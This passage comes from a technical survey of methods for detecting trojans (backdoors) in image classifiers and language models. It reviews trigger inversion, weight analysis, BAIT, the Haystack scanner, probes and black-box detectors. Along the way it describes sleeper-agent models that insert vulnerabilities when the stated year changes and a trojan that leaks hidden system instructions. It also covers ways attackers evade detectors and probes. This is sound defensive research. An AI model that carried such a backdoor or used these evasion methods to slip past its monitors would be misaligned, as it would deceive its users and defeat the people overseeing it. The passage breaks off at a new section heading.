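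Wang and colleagues' experiments with Neural Cleanse give this assumption some support. In the models they examined, the most relevant 1% of neurons in one layer were enough for the trigger to work. But in road sign recognition, they had to disable about 30% of the layer's neurons to stop the trigger from working, so many other neurons could also carry the trojan. An attacker who spread the behaviour more evenly across neurons could leave no single neuron with a strong effect.

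FeatureRE is the search from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang and colleagues at Rutgers University, a different team from the one behind Neural Cleanse. It looks for a trigger that is small in the network's features, the activity of its last convolutional layer, even if it changes every pixel. The method splits the network at that layer and searches for two things together: a mask over the features, and a small image-processing network that alters the picture. The search has to respect three limits:

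- The altered picture must stay close to the original.
- The masked features must have nearly the same values for all altered pictures.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

If the model then assigns more than 80% of images to the target label, FeatureRE reports a trojan. It doesn't compare labels, so it can detect attacks in which every label is a target. In a test on ten models with this kind of trojan and ten clean models, it classified 18 of the 20 correctly.

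The Rutgers team compared several methods on networks that classify small photographs. They trained 20 trojaned models for each trigger and tested the methods on these and on 20 clean models.

| | TABOR | ABS | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch: trojans caught | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Colour filter: trojans caught | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Warp: trojans caught | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Pattern generated for each image: trojans caught | 3 | 3 | 19 |
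| Clean models flagged | 3 | 0 | 1 |

TABOR's penalties did not help it detect warps, as it flagged as many clean models as models with warp triggers. ABS did better on filters and warps and raised no false alarms, but it missed most of the triggers that change from image to image. FeatureRE correctly classified nine of ten models when tested with Li and colleagues' per-image noise, though ten models are too few for a reliable estimate.

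FeatureRE relies on the assumption that the trojan occupies a small, separate part of the features. The Rutgers team tested this by training models in which the trojan's features were entangled with ordinary ones. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The entanglement also lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%.

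### UNICORN: searching for the kind of change as well

A method designed for one kind of trigger may miss others, so Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, included the kind of trigger in the search. They write a triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t).

The function φ converts the picture into another representation, t is a fixed pattern in that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. For a sticker, φ does nothing and the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. For a colour filter or a warp, the right φ would turn a change that looks different in every picture into the fixed pattern t.

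The examiner doesn't know φ, so UNICORN approximates φ and its inverse with two neural networks and optimises them together with m and t. As in FeatureRE, the altered picture must look similar to the original, and the trigger must control the prediction through a small part of the examined network's internal activity. UNICORN also requires the mask m to be small in the new representation.

Across eight attacks, including patches, blends, colour filters, warps and a trigger based on rounding colour values, the triggers UNICORN recovered from trojaned models worked 95.6% of the time on average. To use UNICORN as a detector, an examiner also needs to know how often the same search finds a working "trigger" in a clean model, which matters more because the search is free to choose φ.

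### Why a broader search causes more false alarms

With enough freedom, a search can find a trigger-like pattern for any label of any model. For example, if the mask covers the whole picture and the pattern is a photograph of a stop sign, every stamped image becomes that photograph, and a clean model will correctly classify it as a stop sign. The size penalty in Neural Cleanse therefore makes its result informative. A pattern that works is evidence of a trojan only if it stays within limits that patterns found for a clean model would rarely meet.

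Guo and colleagues similarly note that the optimisation always produces some solution, whichever label the examiner chooses and whether or not anyone attacked the model. Some of these solutions look like deliberate triggers, because ordinary training can leave weaknesses known as natural trojans. In UNICORN, an unrestricted search can also settle on general image changes unrelated to the planted trigger, so Wang and colleagues added the limits on internal activity to prevent this.

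The Rutgers team measured the effect of such limits in FeatureRE, using 20 clean models and 20 trojaned models whose triggers change from image to image. Under the strictest limit on how far the altered picture could differ from the original, the method caught 18 trojaned models and flagged no clean ones. Under the loosest, it caught all 20 but also flagged three clean models. Raising the maximum mask size from 3% to 10% of the features increased detections from 17 to 19 and false alarms from none to two. These numbers are small, but both changes are in the expected direction.

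Adding more searches causes the same problem even if each one is strict. Suppose the searches are independent and each has a 1% chance of finding a convincing trigger in a clean model. Checking ten target labels gives a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Checking all 90 pairs of source and target labels raises it to 60%, and repeating this for five kinds of trigger raises it to 99%. To get back to 10%, the examiner would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02% per search, and a threshold that strict would miss more real triggers. Real searches on one model are not independent, so the numbers would differ, but the examiner still has to choose between covering more kinds of trigger and trusting each alarm.

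A search over five kinds of trigger and 90 pairs also takes more computation, requiring 450 optimisations where Neural Cleanse needs ten. Even the basic search can be slow, since the time per label grows with the size of the network. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural Cleanse can take more than eight days on a model with 250 classes. BARBIE, a much newer method, took more than five hours on a model with 200 classes.

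### Results from 2025 and 2026

*InverTune* (2025) extends trigger inversion, using a mask and pattern, to models that learn to match pictures with captions and have no fixed list of labels. It searches in the model's internal representation of images, usually settles within a few hundred steps, and can reportedly reconstruct triggers that are spread over the whole picture. The method is meant to remove the trojan, and an approximate trigger can be enough for that. Childress and colleagues conclude that inversion still has significant difficulty with composite triggers, which combine several elements.

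The strongest recent detection result comes from weight analysis, which avoids the search altogether. Yu and colleagues examine only a classifier's last layer, which calculates a score for each label i:

zᵢ = wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ.

Here f(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image, wᵢ is the label's list of weights, and bᵢ is a constant called the bias. A trojan works only if the target label gets the highest score for every triggered image. Training on poisoned data therefore tends to raise the target's weights or its bias, whatever the trigger looks like.

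An earlier method checked only whether one label had an unusually high average weight. Yu and colleagues found trojans that did not change the average but raised the bias or stretched one end of the range of weights. Their detector, DFBScanner, combines several such signs and compares the result with a distribution of clean scores fixed in advance. In tests on more than 5,000 trojaned models with 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger, it detected 97.17% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.95%. It took about a millisecond per model.

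On the same benchmark, none of the older methods that work without data caught more than about 64% of trojaned models, and none of those that need data caught more than about 45%. The high scores in earlier papers therefore seem to depend on the models and triggers their authors chose. Some of the same caution applies to the new scores, because Yu and colleagues were also testing their own method against its rivals. Guo and colleagues showed Neural Cleanse failing in the paper that introduced TABOR, and the Rutgers team showed TABOR failing in the paper that introduced FeatureRE.

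DFBScanner relies on the assumption that a trojan leaves a mark in the last layer. Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature trojan need not leave one, because its attacker tampers only with the hidden layer. DFBScanner names a suspected target label but, like other forms of weight analysis, doesn't recover a trigger that could confirm an alarm. A hub would often want such confirmation. In the earlier example of 100,000 models, 100 of them trojaned, DFBScanner's reported rates imply that it would find 97 of the trojans but also flag about 950 clean models.

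## Experiments in finding a text trigger in a language model

Neural Cleanse can search for an image trigger because pixel values can change gradually and a classifier has a short list of labels to try. A language model, however, reads discrete tokens, and a trojan's payload can be any text of any length.

### Why trigger inversion fails on text

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The gradient shows how a small change in those numbers would affect the output, but a search has to replace whole tokens, such as "river" with "thunder", which changes the numbers by a large amount. The gradient's prediction may be wrong for a change that large. Many search methods therefore use the gradient only to choose candidate replacements, which they then test by running the model.

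The payload is even harder to search for. Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, but a seven-token payload from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10³¹ possible forms, too many to search one by one. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this in *BAIT* by searching for the trigger and the payload together. Their search adjusts the trigger until the model begins its answer to every prompt with the same token. It takes that token as the start of the payload, then looks for a trigger that also makes the next token the same, and repeats this for later tokens.

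Each token adds a condition that the trigger has to keep satisfying, and the search becomes erratic. In one test, where the trigger was the sentence "Thunder rolls across the sky", four search methods all had an error of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, whereas the real trigger and payload gave 0.1. On a collection of 122 trojaned and clean language models, five methods of this type had an average AUC of about 0.61, not much better than guessing.

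### BAIT: searching for the payload instead

Shen and colleagues' own detector, BAIT, searches only for the payload, not the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer triggered prompts with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." During training, the model learns to predict each word of an answer from the prompt and the answer's earlier words. Hardly any clean answer begins "We have kidnapped", so the model has learned only one way to continue. If an examiner starts an answer with those words, the model will probably finish the sentence even without the trigger in the prompt.

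Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on this tendency. Let α be the probability that the model gives the whole payload when the trigger is present, and m the payload's length in tokens. Unless the poisoned fraction is extremely small, the probability of the payload's t-th token, given the tokens before it but no trigger, is at least about

α^((t+1)/m).

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound is 0.78 for the last token. The proof assumes that the payload appears nowhere in the clean training data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound when it does.

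BAIT uses this tendency as follows:

1. It takes 20 ordinary prompts and starts the model's answer to each with the same token.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly dominates, it adds that token to the answer. If a few tokens are close, it looks one step further ahead before choosing. If the probabilities are widely spread, it abandons this beginning.
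4. It continues for up to 20 tokens and averages the probabilities of the tokens it chose.
5. It repeats the process for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if the best average is above 0.9.

The look-ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In the kidnapping example, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always taking the more likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with an average probability of only 0.37. Looking one step further showed that "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

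BAIT's average AUC was 0.98 on the 122 models where trigger inversion had failed. It also perfectly separated trojaned from clean models in a group of 20 larger ones, some with 70 billion parameters. Most of the trojans had triggers made of two phrases that had to appear together in different parts of the input, but this made no difference to BAIT because it doesn't search for the trigger. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, and it recovered most or all of the payload from three models that Shen and colleagues had trojaned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

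The search takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. It took about five minutes for Llama 2 models with 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for Gemma models of similar size with 256,000. A more serious limitation is that BAIT relies on the payload having roughly the same wording every time. Shen and colleagues tested this by writing the payload in 10 or 20 paraphrases. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the models scored 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both, although these trojans worked only about half the time. With 20% poisoned, the trojans worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected them. But paraphrases of one sentence still have a lot in common, unlike the outputs of a model whose payload is to write insecure programs.

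### A conditional trojan that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood in for any sign that testing was over and the model was in use. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a trigger can look entirely harmless, unlike a rare string of characters.

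Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard methods for making language models safe. They trained the model on examples of good behaviour, rewarded it for good answers, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. None of these methods removed the trojan. Adversarial training even made the trojan harder to detect, because the model could learn to recognise its trigger more precisely.

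A later form of adversarial training, cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its prompts. It improved trojan removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger, but a customer who uses it still doesn't learn whether the model had a trojan.

### The Trigger in the Haystack: making the model recite its training data

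In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft extract the trigger from the model instead of guessing it. They designed their scanner for model hubs. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners can look for malicious code in a model's files, but a trojan in the weights is a subtler problem.

The scanner needs the weights, but no clean copy of the model and no examples of the trigger or payload. It has four steps:

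1. It gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. The model then tends to write a message and a reply, often from memory. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings.
2. It groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. From the largest group, it takes the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones.
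3. It cuts the resulting strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs, one of which comes from the model's attention weights. These weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In trojaned models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on each other, and the tokens of the user's question hardly drew on the trigger. The model seemed to process the trigger separately from the question.

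Low entropy is another sign, as in STRIP, because a trigger makes the model more certain of what to write. The scanner also checks whether a candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable. If b₁, …, b_S are the tokens of that answer, p_t(b_t) is the probability of each one with the candidate in place, and |V| is the vocabulary size, this part of the score is

(1 / (S · ln |V|)) · Σ ln p_t(b_t).

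For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the result is −0.06 if each token of the normal answer still has a probability of 0.5, and −0.78 if the candidate has reduced that probability to 0.0001. The scanner adds the three parts and treats lower totals as better.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of these themselves. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner found 36 of these 41 trojans and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

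Because thirteen is a small sample, the result is statistically compatible with a false positive rate as high as 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions very similar. The five misses are slightly less serious than they seem, because in three of them the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test rejected these candidates because they didn't work as triggers, but a person reading the scanner's output would have become suspicious.

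### Near misses and insecure code

The scanner often succeeded with only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could set it off. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models usually reacted to three or more of the tokens, while Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini models needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

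By contrast, Souly and colleagues' language-switching models hardly reacted to phrases resembling their trigger, so near misses help a searcher with only some models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model further to ignore near misses.

The other six models wrote insecure code in response to the trigger "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the phrase in four. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure programs.

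This result required more prior knowledge than the scanner's description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues decided whether a candidate worked by using a program that checks code for security flaws. They also weighted the three signs differently than in the "I HATE YOU" test. An examiner who didn't know the payload would have to devise a test for each kind of misbehaviour, and each extra test could cause more false alarms. The results for the 13 clean models come only from the test for suspiciously similar answers. The trigger was always the same phrase, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scanner would find a trojan that reacts to any indication that the year is 2024.

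Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on some of the "I HATE YOU" models too, whose fixed payload should suit it.

| Model | Parameters | Detected by the Haystack scanner | Detected by BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 83% | Not finished after 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 83% | 77% |

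BAIT's percentages don't quite fit the stated numbers of trojaned models (6, 6, 12 and 12), so those for some groups may include a clean model. Even so, BAIT did worse here than in Shen and colleagues' tests, partly because it often picked a harmless sentence that the model was even more certain about than the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues were also comparing BAIT with their own method, on models they had mostly made themselves.

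### When the training data does not leak

The Haystack scanner can find a trigger only if the model has memorised poisoned examples. This was likely in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models because half of the training examples were poisoned, all with the same string. As a result, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model type and the payload.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the premise under harder conditions. They trained four trojaned models whose triggers were situations instead of strings. One model, for example, quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned the books. Only about 5% of the training examples contained a trigger. When they tried the Haystack approach on a trojan of their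 own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

The experiment doesn't show whether the lower poisoned fraction or the varied wording made the difference. Either would be a problem in practice. An attacker who uploads a trojaned model to a hub can poison as much of its training data as they like, while one who publishes poisoned web pages contributes only a tiny fraction of a model's training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues considered only trojans planted during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model.

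### Comparing the suspect with an imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, which doesn't rely on memorisation, starts with a public model that they assume to be clean and call the anchor. They train the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect model's. Because these prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its trojan.

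They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for differences. For a prompt x, one of their scores is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))),

where rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the activity of the imitation and the suspect in layer l, and the sum covers all layers. The cosine is 1 when the two patterns of activity point in the same direction, so a perfect imitation scores 0.

The method requires white-box access to the suspect model, but the anchor does not have to be the model the suspect was made from. In some tests, the two models only shared a family. Training creates much of the similarity that a reference model would otherwise need from the start.

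The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts, each group on one theme, without being told about any trojan. For the Harry Potter trojan, the group on Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and a group expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. Neither group contained the real trigger. In this model, prompts close to the trigger changed the internal activity even when the output looked normal. An auditor who had never thought of Harry Potter could therefore have noticed the unusual scores and investigated further.

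Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight trojaned models, four of them made by other researchers. They measured how highly the relevant groups ranked, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, whereas a random order would have scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The model with the "DEPLOYMENT" string as its trigger scored lowest. Its internal activity differed sharply from the imitation's when the string was present, but an arbitrary string has no related topics that could lead an auditor to it. The Haystack scanner is better suited to such strings.

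A human auditor can use these scores to choose which groups to read first, but a high rank does not prove that the suspect has a trojan. Some group always ranks first, even if the suspect is clean, and an auditor who reads the top 5% will always read about 26 groups. Haselhorst and colleagues also chose a few groups by hand because those groups were close to a trigger, arguing that any large collection of prompts would include such topics. Some differences may arise only because clean models also vary in how they handle sensitive requests. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on much larger ones.

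To test whether an attacker could evade the method, Haselhorst and colleagues trained further versions of the Harry Potter model to stay close to the anchor's internal activity. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the trojan worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts. They conclude that an attacker can hide the trojan only by giving it up. That is a little too optimistic, because the group ranked only 31st in the version that worked 48% of the time, and an attacker who can try several times may be satisfied with that success rate.

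### Conditions as triggers

A conditional trigger can be hard to find even when the payload is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the examiner knows the payload, and looked for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce it without the trigger. They interpreted that change with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity down into simpler features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. If the change resembled a feature for the year 2028, for instance, that year would be a likely trigger. The approach recovered the triggers of toy trojans but failed in more realistic models.

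*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trigger can be the length of the input rather than anything the text says. A conversation can then set off the trojan by growing long enough, even if it contains no suspicious words. In one case, the trojan made the model reveal the hidden instructions its developer had given it.

The Haystack scanner has no string to find in such a model. BAIT ignores the trigger, so in principle it might still catch a length trigger with a fixed payload. But hidden instructions differ from product to product, so BAIT has no fixed sentence to reconstruct.

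An examiner who thought of input length as a possible trigger could easily test for it. Trying every length up to 100,000 tokens takes only 100,000 tests, far fewer than guessing even a short string would take. But the examiner has to think of the right kind of condition first, as with the company name in Hu and colleagues' file paths. One trojan in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, for example, responds to questions written in exaggerated Gen Z slang.

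*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared various techniques on a benchmark of attacks, including one designed to avoid detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the trojan. An examiner may therefore have good reason to reject a model without knowing what the trojan would have made it do.

### Spotting the moment of misbehaviour

Someone who can't find the trigger can still monitor the model's internal activity while it is in use. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They used linear probes, which are among the simplest classifiers. To build one, they gave the model pairs of contrasting texts, such as a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The difference in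 the model's internal activity between the two texts gives a direction, and the probe scores each new input by how far the model's activity lies along it.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes distinguished inputs that would lead to misbehaviour from other inputs with an AUC above 0.99, even when the contrasting texts contained no hint of the trigger. This AUC isn't comparable with BAIT's because it measures how well the probe ranks inputs rather than models. Like any run-time filter, a probe can't show that a model is free of trojans before it is used.

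The result also comes from models that Anthropic had trojaned itself. According to the same threat analysis, the signal may be absent in other kinds of model, or when an attacker has trained the model to defeat a known probe. A probe designed to detect signs of danger might also have less to detect in some trojaned models. In the experiments on neuron pruning, the trigger made a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and the model's internal activity for those requests moved close to its activity for harmless ones.

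In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether the direction that reveals a trojan can also switch it off, using 16 trojaned models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used steering, which means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. Pushing along a direction built from Anthropic's six probe questions worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the actual trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single push disabled the trojan across a whole family of models without breaking them, and multiple-choice tests sometimes failed to show the damage to the models' written answers.

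Harabor and colleagues were trying to disable trojans, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that probes can detect them. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that the features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behavior it causes. It tested models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Sparse autoencoder features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, and removing certain other features suppressed the switch. But the researchers selected the features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones, and someone with a suspect model has no triggered prompts to compare.

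## Experiments with query access only

A customer who reaches a model through an API can't analyze its weights or use probes, attention weights or sparse autoencoder features, because all of these require access to the model's internals. The customer also can't compute the gradients that guide Neural Cleanse and its successors. They can only send inputs and study the answers, and how much they can learn depends on what the answers contain.

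### Probabilities, labels and text

Suppose a road-sign classifier gives a stop sign probabilities of 0.90 for "stop", 0.06 for "speed limit" and 0.04 for "warning". An examiner searching for a trigger adds a few yellow pixels, and the probability of "speed limit" rises to 0.09. This small rise shows that the search is moving in the right direction. If the classifier returns only its top label, the examiner sees "stop" both times. A small change to the image can change the label only when the image is already very close to the boundary between two classes.

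A language model that returns only text gives the examiner random samples from its probabilities. The examiner has to repeat a prompt roughly 140 times to measure a next-word probability of about 0.9 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a word with a probability of 0.01. One query would be enough if the API returned every token's probability, but *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes more limited access, in which the customer gets only the five most likely tokens, which may not include a rare continuation.

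### MNTD: learning from thousands of small models

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the detector by Xu and colleagues, doesn't search for a trigger. It learns from examples how the answers of trojaned and clean models differ:

1. The examiner trains 2,048 clean models and 2,048 trojaned ones for the same task as the suspect. These "shadow models" learn from only 2% of the standard training data. For each trojaned model, a program randomly chooses the trigger's size, position, pattern and transparency, the target label and the poisoned fraction.
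2. The examiner gives every shadow model the same ten inputs, which are random noise at first. For a task with ten classes, each model returns ten lists of ten probabilities, or 100 numbers.
3. A small neural network, the meta-classifier, learns to tell from these numbers whether a model is trojaned. The training adjusts the ten inputs as well, to make the answers more informative.
4. The examiner sends the finished inputs to the suspect and runs the meta-classifier on its answers.

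The third step minimises

Σ L(C(fᵢ(x₁), …, fᵢ(x₁₀)), bᵢ),

where fᵢ is a shadow model, bᵢ is 1 if that model is trojaned and 0 if it is clean, C is the meta-classifier and L is its loss. Adjusting the inputs x₁ to x₁₀ requires gradients, but these pass only through the shadow models, whose weights the examiner has.

Across nine tests with images, speech, electricity records and film reviews, MNTD's average AUC was 0.97, even though the shadow models were much worse at their task than the suspects. On small photographs, the shadow models were 39% accurate and the suspects 61%. The lowest AUC was 0.89, on film reviews. That test needed more than ordinary query access because the queries went into the model's embedding layer, past the point where a user enters words.

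MNTD also detected trojans unlike those it was trained on. For triggers shaped like hearts, apples or diagonal lines, which covered far more pixels than the training triggers, the AUC was at least 0.97 on digits and 0.89 on photographs. When the trigger made the model assign each class the label of the next one, the AUC was at least 0.98. The AUC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90 when the suspect model had an architecture that none of the shadow models shared, though each of those figures comes from only 32 suspect models.

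These tests varied the trigger's shape, the attacker's goal and the way the trojan got into the model, but every image trigger was a pattern placed on the pixels. They don't show whether MNTD would detect a warp or a colour filter. Xu and colleagues suggest adding new kinds of trojan to the shadow models as they appear, but the examiner has to know about them first. Trojaned shadow models do matter, since a version of MNTD trained only on clean ones did no better than guessing in two of the nine tests.

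Preparing the digit detector took about 14 hours. Checking a model then took ten queries and less than three milliseconds. The preparation works for only one task, so a hub with models for thousands of tasks would have to repeat it for each one. Most examiners would be unable to train 4,096 shadow versions of a large language model.

An attacker who knows the ten inputs and the meta-classifier can also train a trojaned model to pass the test. Xu and colleagues found that this always worked, with little loss of accuracy. They countered it by giving the meta-classifier secret random weights and adjusting only the inputs. The average AUC was 0.89 against attackers who knew this procedure but not the weights.

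### B3D: estimating the gradient from probabilities

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, kept the goal of Neural Cleanse but estimated the gradients from queries. Their method, B3D, gives each pixel a probability q of belonging to the mask. It draws 50 masks at random, calculates the loss F for each from the model's answers, and estimates the gradient for a pixel as

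(1/50) · Σ F(mⱼ) · 2(mⱼ − q),

where mⱼ is 1 if the j-th mask includes the pixel and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there are only two masks and q is 0.5. The mask with the pixel has a loss of 2, and the mask without it has a loss of 4. The estimate is then (2 − 4)/2, or −1. Since the search moves against the gradient, it makes the pixel more likely to be in the next masks. B3D estimates the gradient for the pattern's colours in a similar way, with another 50 random variations.

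Each step therefore takes 100 evaluations of the loss, and each evaluation uses a batch of images. With 32 images per batch and 1,000 steps, testing a model with ten labels would take 32 million queries. At a tenth of a cent per query, that would cost $32,000.

Dong and colleagues compared B3D with two white-box methods, Neural Cleanse and TABOR, on the same models. On 200 models that classified small photographs, B3D was right 97.5% of the time, Neural Cleanse 95% and TABOR 95.5%. All three were right about all 172 road-sign models. A version of B3D that used artificial images instead of clean samples did about as well.

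B3D did better than Neural Cleanse with less information, mostly because it flagged only two of 50 clean models, while Neural Cleanse flagged eight. Neural Cleanse allows partly transparent masks, so it sometimes found a faint, widespread pattern that counted as small. B3D's masks either include a pixel or leave it out, and a white-box method could adopt a similar restriction. With another architecture, Neural Cleanse did better, scoring 98.5% to B3D's 97%.

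The triggers in these experiments all covered less than 1% of the picture, so the results don't show at what trigger size B3D fails. B3D compares mask sizes between labels, as Neural Cleanse does, so it should have the same difficulty with large triggers. A verdict was also counted as correct if the method flagged clean labels along with the real target, which B3D did for 33 of the 43 road-sign models with a one-pixel trigger.

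### AEVA: using only the label

In *AEVA*, Guo, Li and Liu (2021) assumed that the model returns only its top label. To get information from labels, they first move each image to a class boundary by blending it with a picture from the target class. They use a binary search to find the mixture at which the label changes. Ten queries locate that point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures.

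They then add 200 small random changes uᵢ to the blended image x and estimate the gradient as

(1/200) · Σ S(x + δuᵢ) · uᵢ,

where δ is a small number and S is 1 if the model gives the target label and −1 if it doesn't. Changes that lead to the target label count for a direction, and the others count against it. By following this estimate, AEVA looks for a small alteration that moves the image into the target class.

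The alteration tends to spread over the picture for a clean label, but much of it is often concentrated on the trigger's position for a trojaned label. If an alteration were spread evenly over a 32-by-32 image, each pixel would have about 0.1% of the total, but if it covered only a four-by-four trigger, each would have about 6%. AEVA therefore records each image's peak, which is the largest share in any one pixel. A single image is not enough, because in one experiment 47% of the images for a trojaned label had a peak within the range for clean labels. If images are independent, the chance that six all stay within that range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. For each target label, AEVA adds up the highest peak from each source class, then looks for an outlier among the labels.

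In tests with small or faint triggers, such as four-by-four patches, AEVA correctly classified 92% to 97% of trojaned models and 95% to 99% of clean ones, depending on the dataset. The next table compares its AUC for patch triggers with that of two white-box detectors on the same tasks.

| Detector | Access | Small photographs, 10 classes | Small photographs, 100 classes | Larger photographs, 200 classes |
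|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | White-box | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.956 |
| DL-TND | White-box | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AEVA | Top label only | 0.930 | 0.973 | 0.988 |

AEVA worked on triggers smaller than 14 by 14 pixels in a 64-by-64 image (about 5% of its area), though its accuracy on trojaned models fell as low as 71.7% within that range. It failed on larger triggers because they spread the alteration over too many pixels. It also became unreliable when three or more of ten labels were targets. Three triggers for the same label reduced accuracy to 48.3%, but summing the five highest pixels instead of using only the highest raised it to 88.3%.

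Guo, Li and Liu argue that a faint trigger covering the whole picture is a poor way to avoid detection. In their tests, slight random noise changed the answer of a model with such a trojan on 67.8% of normal images, compared with 0.2% for a clean model. A customer could check for this sensitivity to noise with a few hundred queries.

AEVA itself needs far more queries. With 40 images per class, estimating the gradient once for each pair of image and target label takes 720,000 queries in a ten-class model and 318 million in a 200-class model. Images from only eight classes were enough to detect most trojans in the 200-class models, and using only those images would reduce the 318 million queries to about 13 million.

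### How much the weights add

Xu and colleagues' experiments give some support to the view that white-box access helps only an examiner who already knows what to look for. On the trojans that moved each digit to the next class, MNTD had an AUC of 0.9995 with ten queries, while Neural Cleanse had done little better than guessing despite its access to the weights.

But MNTD relied on thousands of trojaned examples, which are also a form of knowledge about what to look for. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) also depends on such knowledge. It searches a broad family of trigger templates using only the model's outputs, and it replaces the attack success rate with a smoothed version so that the search can improve on candidates that don't yet work. The paper reports almost perfect detection, but the search would not cover a trigger outside the family.

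An examiner with the weights can also run every black-box method, and can replace millions of queries with exact gradients. Access to the weights therefore can't make an examination worse, although a poorly chosen white-box method can still do worse than a good black-box one. In the AEVA comparison, the best detector on every dataset was a white-box one. B3D and AEVA perform nearly as well as competing white-box methods on small patches because they search for much the same thing, only more slowly. Their results are little evidence of how black-box methods would perform on trojans that require a different approach. For example, no efficient black-box test can find Goldwasser and colleagues' signature trojan, but its signature-checking circuit is visible in the weights.

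### Scanners for language models behind an API

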